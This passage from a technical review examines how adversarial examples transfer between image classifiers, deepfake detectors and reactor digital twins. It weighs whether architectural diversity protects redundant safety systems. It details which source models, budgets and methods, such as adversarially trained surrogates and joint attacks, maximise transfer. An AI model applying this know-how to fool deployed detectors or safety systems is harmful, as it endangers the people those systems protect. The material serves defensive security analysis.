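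Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its answer, first towards an adversarial example, then towards the nearest image of another class, and then in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. An attack that goes a little further than it needs to cross one boundary will therefore usually cross both.

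Adversarial training moved the target's decision boundary, but not far enough to stop attacks from transferring. The average distance between the boundaries of an ordinary source network and its target, measured in the adversarial direction, was 0.32, and it rose to 0.63 when the target had undergone adversarial training. The attack had to move an input 1.64 to fool the source, so moving it about 2.27 was enough to fool the adversarially trained target too. That is less than half the 5 allowed.

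Their next attack used no source model. They separately averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST, then shifted each digit in the direction from its own class average to the other. The result still looks like the original digit, sometimes with a faint ghost of the other one.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
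| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The attack depends only on the data, yet it harms every model. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it must fool a model on some inputs if two main conditions hold: the weights of the model's last layer point broadly along the difference between the class averages, and the earlier layers preserve the direction of the attack's shift. The convolutional network does not meet the second condition and was the least affected, but it still misread 24% of the digits.

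### Fragile features in the data

Networks find patterns in a dataset that are much subtler than an average digit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many of these patterns are predictive but easily disrupted by small changes to the input, and that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, because f(x) then tends to have the same sign as y. It is fragile, or "non-robust", if an attacker who makes the worst allowed change to every image can push that average below zero. For example, a faint texture that occurred mainly on stop signs would be useful but fragile. Training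 rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is fragile.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set with labels that look wrong to people. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, very slightly until a standard network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. They chose the wrong classes by a fixed rule, so if one picture of a dog was labelled "cat", every other dog was too. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

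If the new network had learned from what people see, it would have called dogs cats and scored below the 10% expected from guessing. It scored 43.7%, so the slight alterations must have contained information about cats that also occurs in unaltered photographs of them. The same procedure on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave 64.4%. Choosing the wrong classes at random instead gave higher scores, 63.3% and 87.9%, but this is weaker evidence because the new labels can then carry a little information about what is visible.

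To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample for a correlation, but we would expect this pattern if transfer depends on networks learning the same fragile features.

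Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples designed not to transfer. A network trained on these did not become a good classifier, so they apparently contained no useful features. This supports the explanation of transfer, but it also means that fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Some appear to be flaws of a single network, and a second channel would help against these.

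### Vulnerable models that do not share attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the pessimistic hypothesis that adversarial examples made on one model will transfer to another if both models are accurate on a task and easy to fool. They give two counterexamples.

Suppose two models learn from separate parts of the input, such as the left and right halves of an image. An attack designed to mislead the model that sees the left half changes nothing in the right half, so it cannot transfer, even though both models may be very easy to fool.

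The other is an experiment in which both models receive the whole image. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic model, which also adds weighted products of pairs of pixels, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then allowed pixels to take negative values and changed two pixels near the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

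The product of the two pixels now separates the classes perfectly, and the quadratic model learns to use it. The linear model ignores the mark, because no weighted sum of the two pixels can tell the patterns apart. A small change can still fool either model, but the change that fools one does not fool the other. A standard gradient attack works on the linear model, while the quadratic model fails when the attacker changes the signs at the centre so that the product reverses.

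For an attack to transfer, both models must be vulnerable and must rely on the same features. These two models learned from the same images but relied on different features. This is the best theoretical case for diversity, since a difference in model type was enough to stop transfer completely.

However, it does not stop a joint attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker can fool the linear and quadratic models together by combining the two changes. They also note that, in the thought experiment, an attack made on a model of the full image should fool both halves. If the budget limits each pixel separately, changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change, so the combined attack need not be more visible at any one pixel than the attacks it combines.

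They built the mark in by hand and left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a near-zero transfer rate on a practical task, 0.6% between two convolutional networks, ProtoPNet-VGG16 and ResNet20, though no model in the study reached zero. The rate counts every error the target makes on the altered images, so true transfer may be lower. But a low rate could also mean the attack was weak, and it does not establish that the two networks use different features.

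### Whether similar networks share more attacks

If transfer depends on shared features, the similarity between two networks might predict it, and an engineer could then choose a dissimilar pair without testing attacks. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this prediction with 20 convolutional networks and 14 attacks. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the layers of two networks respond to the same images and gives a score between 0 and 1.

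The similarity between two networks did not correlate consistently with the rate at which attacks transferred between them. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, scored 0.57 but had one of the lowest transfer rates. A decision tree did predict the rates for some attacks from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that use only a model's outputs, 96% of the tree's predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate. For white-box attacks as a group, only about 3% were, and guessing the average rate would have done better.

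Even the tree's successful predictions may not have depended on similarity. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, so the tree could have learned which networks are generally easy to fool. Klause and Bunzel could not find a pattern in the tree that explained its accuracy. The success rates are also odd, because several attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time after transfer, while attacks on the network they were made for averaged only 87%. All the networks were convolutional, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, so the study does not show whether a much less similar pair, such as a convolutional network and a transformer, would share fewer attacks.

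A theoretical result from the same year suggests why internal similarity could be a poor guide. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on the input from attacks on a network's internal representation, the numbers that its layers pass on. Suppose a network converts an image x into a representation φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w to get its answer. A second network scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

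first network: w · φ(x)

second network: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

The two expressions are equal for every image, so any altered image does the same damage to both networks. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to each network's representation, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. These are equal only if Q leaves the component of δ along w unchanged. If Q is a random rotation of a representation with H numbers, the second network's output moves on average by about √(2/(πH)) as much as the first's. For H = 512 that is 3.5%, and the shift is as likely to help the network as to harm it.

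Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in the random seed used in training. Changes to the images worked about as well on new networks as on those they were made for, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers rarely transferred, except occasionally at the first layer. The theory concerns networks that compute the same function, and the test used a single architecture, so neither measures how much diversity helps. But they show that two networks can differ internally and still fail on the same images. Someone who alters a stop sign changes the input, which is what the vehicle's two networks have most in common.

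### Data and design

The fragile-features account attributes the weakness to the data. To support this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a training set to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced classifiers with considerable resistance to attack, even when their architecture differed from that of the network used to build the set. For a simple mathematical case with two bell-shaped clusters of data, they also proved that the standard classifier's vulnerability depends entirely on the distribution of the data. The attack with class averages also supports this account. If a fragile pattern helps to recognise stop signs in the training photographs, training encourages both a convolutional network and a transformer to learn it, and changing the architecture does not remove the pattern from the data.

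Gradient size and smoothness, by contrast, depend partly on the model, and designers can change them. Alignment depends on both the source and the target, and recent experiments suggest that their architectures matter as well as the data. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than from a ResNet to other architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on ordinary networks tend to transfer only to targets with closely related architectures. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial training can align the weak points of different architectures.

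Transfer may also depend on what a network learned before its final training. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the relationship between source and target, and was strongly associated with shared pretraining, in which both detectors start from the same previously trained network. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Two teams with no contact could download the same pretrained network and still earn the IEC checklist's points for separate designers.

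## Measured transfer between pairs of models

The vehicle's two networks share a task, a camera and possibly pretraining, so some attacks on one will probably fool the other, though only an experiment can show how many.

In the standard experiment, researchers alter images to fool the source model, without using the target model's weights or outputs. They then test the same altered images on the target and report the transfer rate. They usually test the images on the source as well, because a low transfer rate means little if the attack failed on the source too.

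The same target model can look almost immune or almost defenceless, depending on the perturbation budget, attack goal, attack method and source model the experimenter chooses.

### One pair of networks, many transfer rates

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang and colleagues varied all four choices. They altered 500 photographs to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on ConvNeXt-B, which is also convolutional, and on two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. All four networks had classified every original photograph correctly, so no existing error could count as a successful attack.

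The plain attack in the table follows the source model's gradient for ten steps. OPS, the most successful of six attacks designed to transfer, also transforms the image while optimising the change, so that the change depends less on how the source model responds to one exact image.

| Goal | Budget | Attack | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 4/255 | Plain | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
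| Any wrong answer | 4/255 | OPS | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Any wrong answer | 16/255 | Plain | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Any wrong answer | 16/255 | OPS | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 4/255 | OPS | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 16/255 | OPS | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 11.7% |

In every row, the attack fooled ResNet-50, the source model, on at least 95% of the photographs, so failed attacks on that model do not explain the low transfer rates.

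ResNet-50 and ViT-B are the kind of pair that the vehicle would use. For this pair, the plain attack at 4/255 made ViT-B misclassify 7 of the 500 photographs, while OPS at 16/255 made it misclassify 325. An engineer who saw only the first result would conclude that the difference in design had nearly solved the problem.

The attack method mattered more as the perturbation budget grew. OPS transferred about five times as often as the plain attack at 4/255 and nearly twelve times as often at 16/255. Increasing the budget alone helped the plain attack much less, as most of the extra perturbation worked only on ResNet-50.

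Targeted attacks transferred far less. At 16/255 the plain attack never made another network give the chosen wrong answer, and at 4/255 even OPS almost never did. Making both of the vehicle's networks detect a stop sign on an open road is therefore much harder than making both miss a real one. This gives little protection under one-out-of-two voting, because a false detection by one network is enough to make the vehicle brake.

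Transfer also depends on the source model. Wang and colleagues used OPS on an ordinary ConvNeXt-B instead of ResNet-50, both of which an attacker can download. The average at 16/255 rose from 71.9% to 95.5%, and ViT-B misclassified 92.8% of the photographs.

### Whether large budgets overstate shared weakness

Research on transfer often allows perturbations of up to 16/255, but Wang and colleagues argue that this limit exaggerates how much networks have in common. A change that large can damage the picture enough to lower the accuracy of many networks, even if each fails for its own reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore use the untargeted test at 4/255 as their main one. They add targeted attacks as a further check, because general damage to a picture seldom produces one particular wrong answer.

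Their results support part of this argument. The average success rate for OPS at 16/255 falls from 71.9% to 11.7% when the target has to give an answer chosen by the attacker, so most of its untargeted successes did not make the target repeat the source's error. But a target guessing among the 1,000 classes would give the chosen answer only about 0.1% of the time, and a rate over a hundred times higher is hard to explain without some shared weakness. A change of 16/255 is also not large enough by itself to make a photograph unreadable to the networks, since the plain attack had the same limit and fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time.

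A more direct test would be to add each change to a photograph other than the one it was made for. A change that degrades images in general should still lower the target's accuracy, whereas one tailored to its original photograph should lose most of its effect.

If both networks miss a sign that a person can still read, the vehicle runs the sign whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the networks share a weakness, a second network with different training might help. If both handle damaged pictures poorly, each needs to become more tolerant of damage, and replacing one with a different design may achieve little.

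### Adversarial training and transfer

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples so that small changes fool it less often, also makes the network a better source for attacks on others. Wang and colleagues used the plain attack at 16/255 on an adversarially trained Swin-B, and the altered photographs fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. The ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the source, misclassified 95.6% of them, and the other three networks averaged 72.8%. The same attack with the same budget had averaged 6.2% with the ordinary ResNet-50 as its source.

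Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had already reported this effect in 2021, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They found that targeted attacks transfer much better when they are made on "slightly robust" source models, which are trained to resist only small changes. The improvement held even between convolutional networks and transformers.

Mohamed Awad and colleagues examined the effect on a larger scale in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025). They adversarially trained 36 architectures that already had ordinary versions. The transfer tests used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, with 2,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, identifies the pixels that contribute most to the source's answer as the picture brightens from black to normal.

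The reported figures are the target's accuracy after the attack. They are hard to compare because adversarial training had already lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. The last column below corrects for this by giving the approximate share of the target's correct answers lost to the attack.

| Source | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
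| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against attacks made on ordinary networks, but poorly against attacks made on other adversarially trained networks. If a company strengthened both of the vehicle's networks this way and tested them only with images altered on an ordinary network, the test would understate the risk. An attacker who altered the images on an adversarially trained network could do over three times as much damage.

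Differences in design also gave less protection when the models were adversarially trained. Attacks made on the three ordinary convolutional sources reduced the correct answers of an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by about 37%. When both the sources and the transformer were adversarially trained, the reduction was about 72%.

### Why adversarially trained networks resemble one another

Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary networks rely partly on fragile features. If so, two networks can rely on different ones. Adversarial training discourages a network from using any feature that a small change to the input can reverse. This leaves fewer useful features, so networks with different architectures are more likely to use the same ones. An attack that does disturb these features in one network then has a good chance of disturbing them in another.

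Two observations support this account. Wang and colleagues marked each pixel value according to whether raising it would increase a network's loss, reduce it or hardly affect it. The maps had almost nothing in common for pairs of ordinary networks, but agreed to some extent for every pair of adversarially trained ones. In an example from Awad and colleagues, the pixels that contributed most to an adversarially trained network's answer lay on an ostrich's head, body and legs. For the ordinary version of the same network, they lay mostly on the texture of the feathers and patches of background.

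The account also explains why transfer is stronger in one direction. A change to the bird's outline affects nearly any network, but a change to the background may not affect a network that does not rely on it. In Wang and colleagues' test of two ResNet-50s at 4/255, the plain attack transferred from the adversarially trained version to the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, and from the ordinary version to the adversarially trained one 0.4%.

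Those two networks have the same architecture, yet fewer attacks transfer between them than from the ordinary ResNet-50 to an ordinary Swin-B. A difference in training can therefore reduce the failures two channels share more than a difference in architecture can. However, some of the protection comes from the adversarially trained network being hard to fool. Even a white-box attack at 4/255 succeeded against it only 32.2% of the time.

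To allow for this, Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. Among their four adversarially trained networks, attacks made on one network fooled another between a tenth and a third as often as white-box attacks did. For the ordinary networks, which white-box attacks fool nearly every time, this ratio was about 3% for the plain attack.

A pair of adversarially trained models can still be the safer choice. The figures below are averages for OPS from ResNet-50 to the other three architectures, with all four networks trained in the way shown.

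| Budget | All networks ordinary | All networks adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| 16/255 | 71.9% | 40.0% |

At 16/255, this conflicts with the results of Awad and colleagues, who found more transfer between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones. The most likely reason is that their adversarial training was weaker, using changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the size allowed in the attack. A plain white-box attack at 4/255 removed about 78% of their ResNet-50's correct answers, compared with 32.2% for the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested. Weak adversarial training seems to give networks much of the similarity that stronger training produces, but little of its resistance to attack. An engineer who relies on adversarial training should therefore measure transfer with changes well above the size used in training.

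### Different filters in front of one network

Another common defence, purification, filters each image before the network classifies it. Wang and colleagues tested eight filters. The three simple ones were JPEG compression and two kinds of smoothing, one of which added noise. The other five used diffusion models, which typically add noise to an image and then reconstruct a clean version. The designs are very different, so a safety argument might claim diversity credit for two channels that used different filters.

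Wang and colleagues first attacked the source network without a filter, using perturbations of size 4/255. Between 5.0% and 24.8% of the altered images succeeded against the diffusion filters. The researchers then put a small diffusion filter in front of the source network and optimised each change through both, averaging five runs at every step because the filter is random. This took 2.3 minutes per image, and the results transferred to every other filter, at rates from 58.0% to 96.2%. The average was 79.5%, or the published 80.4% if a network with no filter is included.

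Transfer again depended heavily on the source filter. Images developed against a simple smoothing filter fooled the network behind DiffPure, one of the diffusion filters, at most 7.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for images developed against the small diffusion filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter lets through many changes that a strong one removes, so an attacker should develop images against a strong one.

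All the filters fed the same ordinary ResNet-50, so the experiment does not measure transfer between channels that differ in both filter and network. The weak results from the smoothing filters show that transfer is not inevitable when channels share a network. But the 80.4% figure is best read as a warning about channels that differ only in how they clean the image.

A similar experiment used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and replaced only its image encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers. At 4/255, attacks made on the ordinary encoder changed at most 0.6% of the answers from systems with adversarially trained encoders. Attacks made on one adversarially trained encoder changed 6.0% to 11.8% of the answers from systems with a different one. White-box attacks on the same systems changed only 12.8% to 13.8%, so some transferred attacks were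 nearly as effective. The three adversarially trained encoders shared an architecture as well as adversarial training.

### The average source and the best source

Averaging transfer rates over many source models can hide a dangerous one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Rafael Mamede and colleagues, September 2026) measures how much the average hides for deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. The attacker wants the detector to accept a fake.

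The tests used 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (the main body of a network), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the backbones were convolutional and three were transformers. The pretraining used either ImageNet or a face-recognition task. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four types.

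Mamede and colleagues used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT, to alter 2,000 fakes against each of 60 detectors, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW–EOT optimises each change so that it still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks fooled the detector they were made for more than 99% of the time. The researchers counted a fake only if the target detector had caught it before it was altered.

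| Source of the altered image | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the other 59 detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best source for each image, with the target's backbone and full training set excluded | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best source for each image, from all 59 | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The average rate can be low while the best-source rate is high because different sources succeed on different images. If 59 sources each fooled the target on 7.21% of the images, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 98.8% of the images. The measured rate is lower, at 91.90%, because some successes overlap and the sources are far from equal.

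The 64.48% figure is for an attacker with two attacks and 30 or 40 eligible source models, depending on the target. No source has the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's manipulated images, but sources may share the target's pretraining and part of its training data.

Mamede and colleagues call their best-source figures upper bounds because the attacker has to know which altered image will work on the target. An attacker could find this out by testing images on the target or on an identical product they have bought. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback should expect a result closer to the average for the source they pick.

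The best-source rate also counts failures of a single target, whereas a redundant system fails only if the same image fools enough of its channels. An image that fools the vehicle's transformer might have been made on a third network and might leave the convolutional network unaffected. A pair of detectors would therefore not necessarily fail together on 64.48% of images. The rate does show that a detector can be easy to fool with images made on other networks, even when most of those networks individually transfer to it poorly.

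### Which differences reduce transfer

The 60 detectors cover every combination of backbone, pretraining and training data, so Mamede and colleagues could compare pairs that shared one of these factors with pairs that did not, while holding the others fixed. The table gives the average increase in transfer rate, in percentage points, when source and target share each factor.

| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
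|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. The ranking depends on the attack, so no single difference is the best protection against both.

Model family (convolutional network or transformer) has one of the smallest effects in both columns, although it is the difference engineers are most likely to cite. Replacing one of two identical backbones with a different one from the same family brings most of the benefit, and choosing one from the other family adds about 4 or 7 points.

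The effect of pretraining is more worrying for a safety argument, because it can persist even when the networks look nothing alike. Two detectors with different backbones cannot start from the same weights, so "same pretraining" usually means only that they first learned the same task from the same data. Most of the comparisons behind the pretraining figures are between detectors with different backbones. Two teams' detectors can therefore share this weakness even if the teams download different pretrained networks.

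The same results show that deliberate diversity can reduce transfer. Averaged over all backbones and training sets, AutoAttack's transfer rate between detectors was 2% or 3% with different pretraining and 12% with the same pretraining. For CW–EOT, the rates were 6% or 12% with different pretraining and 27% or 33% with the same.

These were not strong detectors, however. They were scored on how often they ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random authentic picture, where guessing would score 50%. Specialised detectors averaged 93.1% on the type of manipulation they had learned, but all 60 detectors averaged only 75.3% on a mixture of types. Networks that have learned such specialised cues may share fewer attacks than two accurate stop-sign detectors would. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training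 runs.

### Low transfer in remote sensing

Some recent studies outside ordinary image classification found little transfer between architectures. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) tested six models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and mark where the land has changed and what it changed from and to, such as from cropland to buildings. Two of the models were convolutional, two used transformers, and two used state-space models, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence.

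With the plain attack and a budget of 2/255 for each image, white-box attacks lowered a model's F-score by 88.11% on average, and attacks made on another model lowered it by 4.43%. These percentages are relative falls in the F-score, not shares of images, and the F-score penalises both missed changes and false ones. By comparison, shifting the images by up to one pixel in each direction lowered the score by about 2%.

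Losses again varied widely around the average. The largest was 26.59%, when Yu and colleagues developed an attack on CPGNet and tested it on BGSNet, which uses the same transformer encoder. The loss in the other direction was 12.76%. Without this pair, the average falls to 3.3%. Attacks between the two state-space models, whose encoders are different sizes of one design, caused losses of 10% to 12%. Attacks between the two convolutional models, which have different encoders, caused losses of about 1% or less.

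Yu and colleagues' result is good evidence that unrelated architectures share few of the directions that a plain attack finds at a small budget. It agrees with the 2.8% transfer rate that Wang and colleagues measured for a plain attack at 4/255. But OPS raised that rate fivefold at the same budget, and Yu and colleagues tested neither attacks designed to transfer nor attacks that query the target. They warn against treating weak average transfer as security against an attacker who lacks access to the model.

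### Reactor models and the case for diverse ensembles

Nuclear engineers have begun to use neural networks in digital twins, computer models that track a working plant from its sensor readings. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four network architectures that predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points inside a heat exchanger. Each takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering the wall at 100 points. On unaltered inputs, all four had errors of 1.3% to 1.5%.

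The attack changes only a few inputs, which can move anywhere within their normal physical ranges rather than by at most a small ε. It finds these changes by differential evolution, which needs no gradients. This search procedure starts with many candidate changes, combines them, and keeps those that increase the prediction error most.

By changing three inputs, Roy and colleagues pushed the error of one architecture, S-DeepONet, above 30% in 94.5% of test cases. For the other three architectures, the share was between 13.1% and 25.2%. The error exceeded 10% in every case for all four. A transfer rate for such models therefore depends heavily on how large an error counts as a failure.

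Reported transfer rates between architectures range from 2% to 36%, which led to the inference that an ensemble of diverse architectures would be naturally robust. An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same prediction task and combine their answers. The inference is reasonable if the attacker has a copy of one model and does not know about the others. Most input changes developed on that copy would leave at least some of the other models nearly correct, and an operator who compared the predictions would see them disagree.

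A low transfer rate does not show that an ensemble is safe from an attacker who knows all its models. A transfer experiment optimises each change against one model, so a low rate means only that such changes rarely happen to harm the others too. In a joint attack, the attacker searches for changes that harm several models at once. Differential evolution could do this if it ranked each candidate by the smallest error it causes in any of the models, rather than by the error it causes in one. A joint attack can defeat two models even when transfer between them is zero, as the case of perpendicular gradients showed.

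Every architecture failed the 10% test in every case, so no member of the ensemble resists the attack by itself. A joint attack might still fail, because the three inputs that mislead one model may not be the three that mislead another. The ensemble would be robust only if the models' vulnerable inputs differed enough that no single set of changes misled all of them, and single-source transfer rates do not measure that.

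Whether an attack needs to transfer also depends on how the ensemble combines its predictions. If it averages four of them, a 40% error in one shifts the average by 10% even when the other three are exactly right, which could be enough to cause a failure.

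## Ensembles built to be diverse

An engineer can choose two networks with different designs and measure how often both fail on the same ordinary images. A safety argument can use that rate directly, but it doesn't include failures that an attacker causes deliberately. Researchers have also tried to train ensembles so that different attacks fool different members.

### Shared errors on ordinary inputs

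In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applies the idea to trained models. He distinguishes model diversity, which comes from using different models, from input diversity, which comes from giving them different inputs, such as images from two cameras at different angles. He measures each by a share, and a lower share means more diversity:

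overlap = inputs that both models get wrong / inputs that the more accurate model gets wrong

repeat = probability that a model gets a second view wrong, given that it got the first wrong

If the more accurate model fails with probability p, both models fail on the same image with probability overlap × p. This has the same form as the main term of the β-factor formula, with the overlap in place of β. If the models fail independently, the overlap equals the failure rate of the less accurate one. An overlap of zero is better than independence, because the two models then never fail together.

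In Machida's numerical example, each model is wrong 20% of the time. The table uses an overlap of 50% and a repeat of 40%.

| System | Probability that every answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| One model, one image | 20% |
| Two models, same image | 10% |
| One model, two images | 8% |
| Two models, each with its own image | 5.5% |

The last figure follows from Machida's derivation. The shortened formula at its end gives 6% because it leaves out two factors. He assumed all the example's inputs and ran no experiment, so the table shows how the measures work but not how diverse real networks are.

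Researchers studying automated driving measured this with small convolutional networks. They used the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two equally accurate networks that seldom fail,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

This is nearly the β-factor formula again. If each of the vehicle's two networks misses one stop sign in 1,000, both miss the same sign 1 time in a million when their errors are independent, and 11 times in a million when their errors have a correlation of 0.01.

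The researchers trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10, and varied what the two networks had in common.

| What the two networks shared | ρ, letters | ρ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| All except architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All except training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

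Changing the architecture made no difference, though the change was only one extra convolutional layer. Separate training data lowered the correlation but also made the networks less accurate, with average accuracy on the letters falling from 91.2% to 89.6%. Judging from the published figures, both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of letters whether they shared everything or nothing. On CIFAR-10, the share that both got wrong rose from about 22% to 26%. A lower correlation therefore helps an engineer only if it comes with fewer joint failures.

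The same team then penalised each network for giving a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A strong penalty lowered the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation near 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to just under 94.5%.

Even if two networks failed independently, it would be hard to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that the correlation between their failures is no higher than 0.001 would take roughly 4 million stop signs. Testing the pair directly against a target of one joint miss in a million would take about 3 million signs without a joint miss, so measuring the correlation doesn't reduce the testing needed.

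Filipiuk and Singh (2022), in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, tested larger networks and more substantial differences in design. They took two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers (a design that uses neither convolution nor attention), and averaged the outputs of two networks at a time. One of their measures is error consistency, κ, which compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

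κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two networks each classify 90% of images correctly. If they failed independently, both would be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, and both are wrong on 7%. When two networks are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation ρ.

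Filipiuk and Singh tested the pairs on photographs with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. The transformers performed better under heavy blur, and the convolutional networks performed better under low contrast. On average, a pair with one network of each kind kept more of its accuracy than a pair of the same kind. This supports the vehicle's design as a defence against ordinary failures.

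A pair of networks can have a high diversity score because one of them is poor. On blurred photographs, the pairs that included an MLP-Mixer had the highest scores, mostly because the Mixer was wrong where its partner was right. An engineer who gave credit for the score alone could replace a good channel with a bad one and claim an improvement.

### Training for different wrong answers

Researchers train an ordinary ensemble by minimising the loss of every member. Diversity methods add a term to that loss. In adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), the term encourages members to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes without pushing them to disagree about the correct one.

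When a network classifies a stop sign, it assigns a probability to every class, perhaps 90% to "stop sign" and 10% to the others. Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, remove the correct class and scale each network's remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. For two networks with an angle φ between these vectors, the measure is

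diversity = 1 − cos²φ

If one network gives its remaining 10% to "speed limit" and the other to "give way", the vectors are perpendicular and the diversity is 1. If both give it to "speed limit", the diversity is 0. The full loss is

loss = ordinary loss − a × entropy − b × log(diversity)

The entropy is higher when the ensemble's average prediction is less certain, and a and b set the strength of each term. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term cannot work alone, because the networks could minimise the loss by assigning 100% probability to the correct class, leaving none to spread over the others.

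The tests used ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The white-box attack was a joint attack that took ten gradient steps against the whole ensemble.

| Measure | Ordinary ensemble | ADP ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of individual networks, unaltered images | 8.3–8.7% | 9.3–9.9% |
| Errors of the ensemble, unaltered images | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε about 2.5/255 | 23.4% | 48.4% |
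| Accuracy under attack, ε about 5/255 | 6.6% | 30.4% |

Training took about 10% longer. Pang and colleagues also report that adversarial examples transferred less between members. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gain in accuracy was smaller. Accuracy under attack at the smaller budget rose from 11.7% to 18.3%, while the individual networks' error rates on unaltered images rose from about 36% to 40%.

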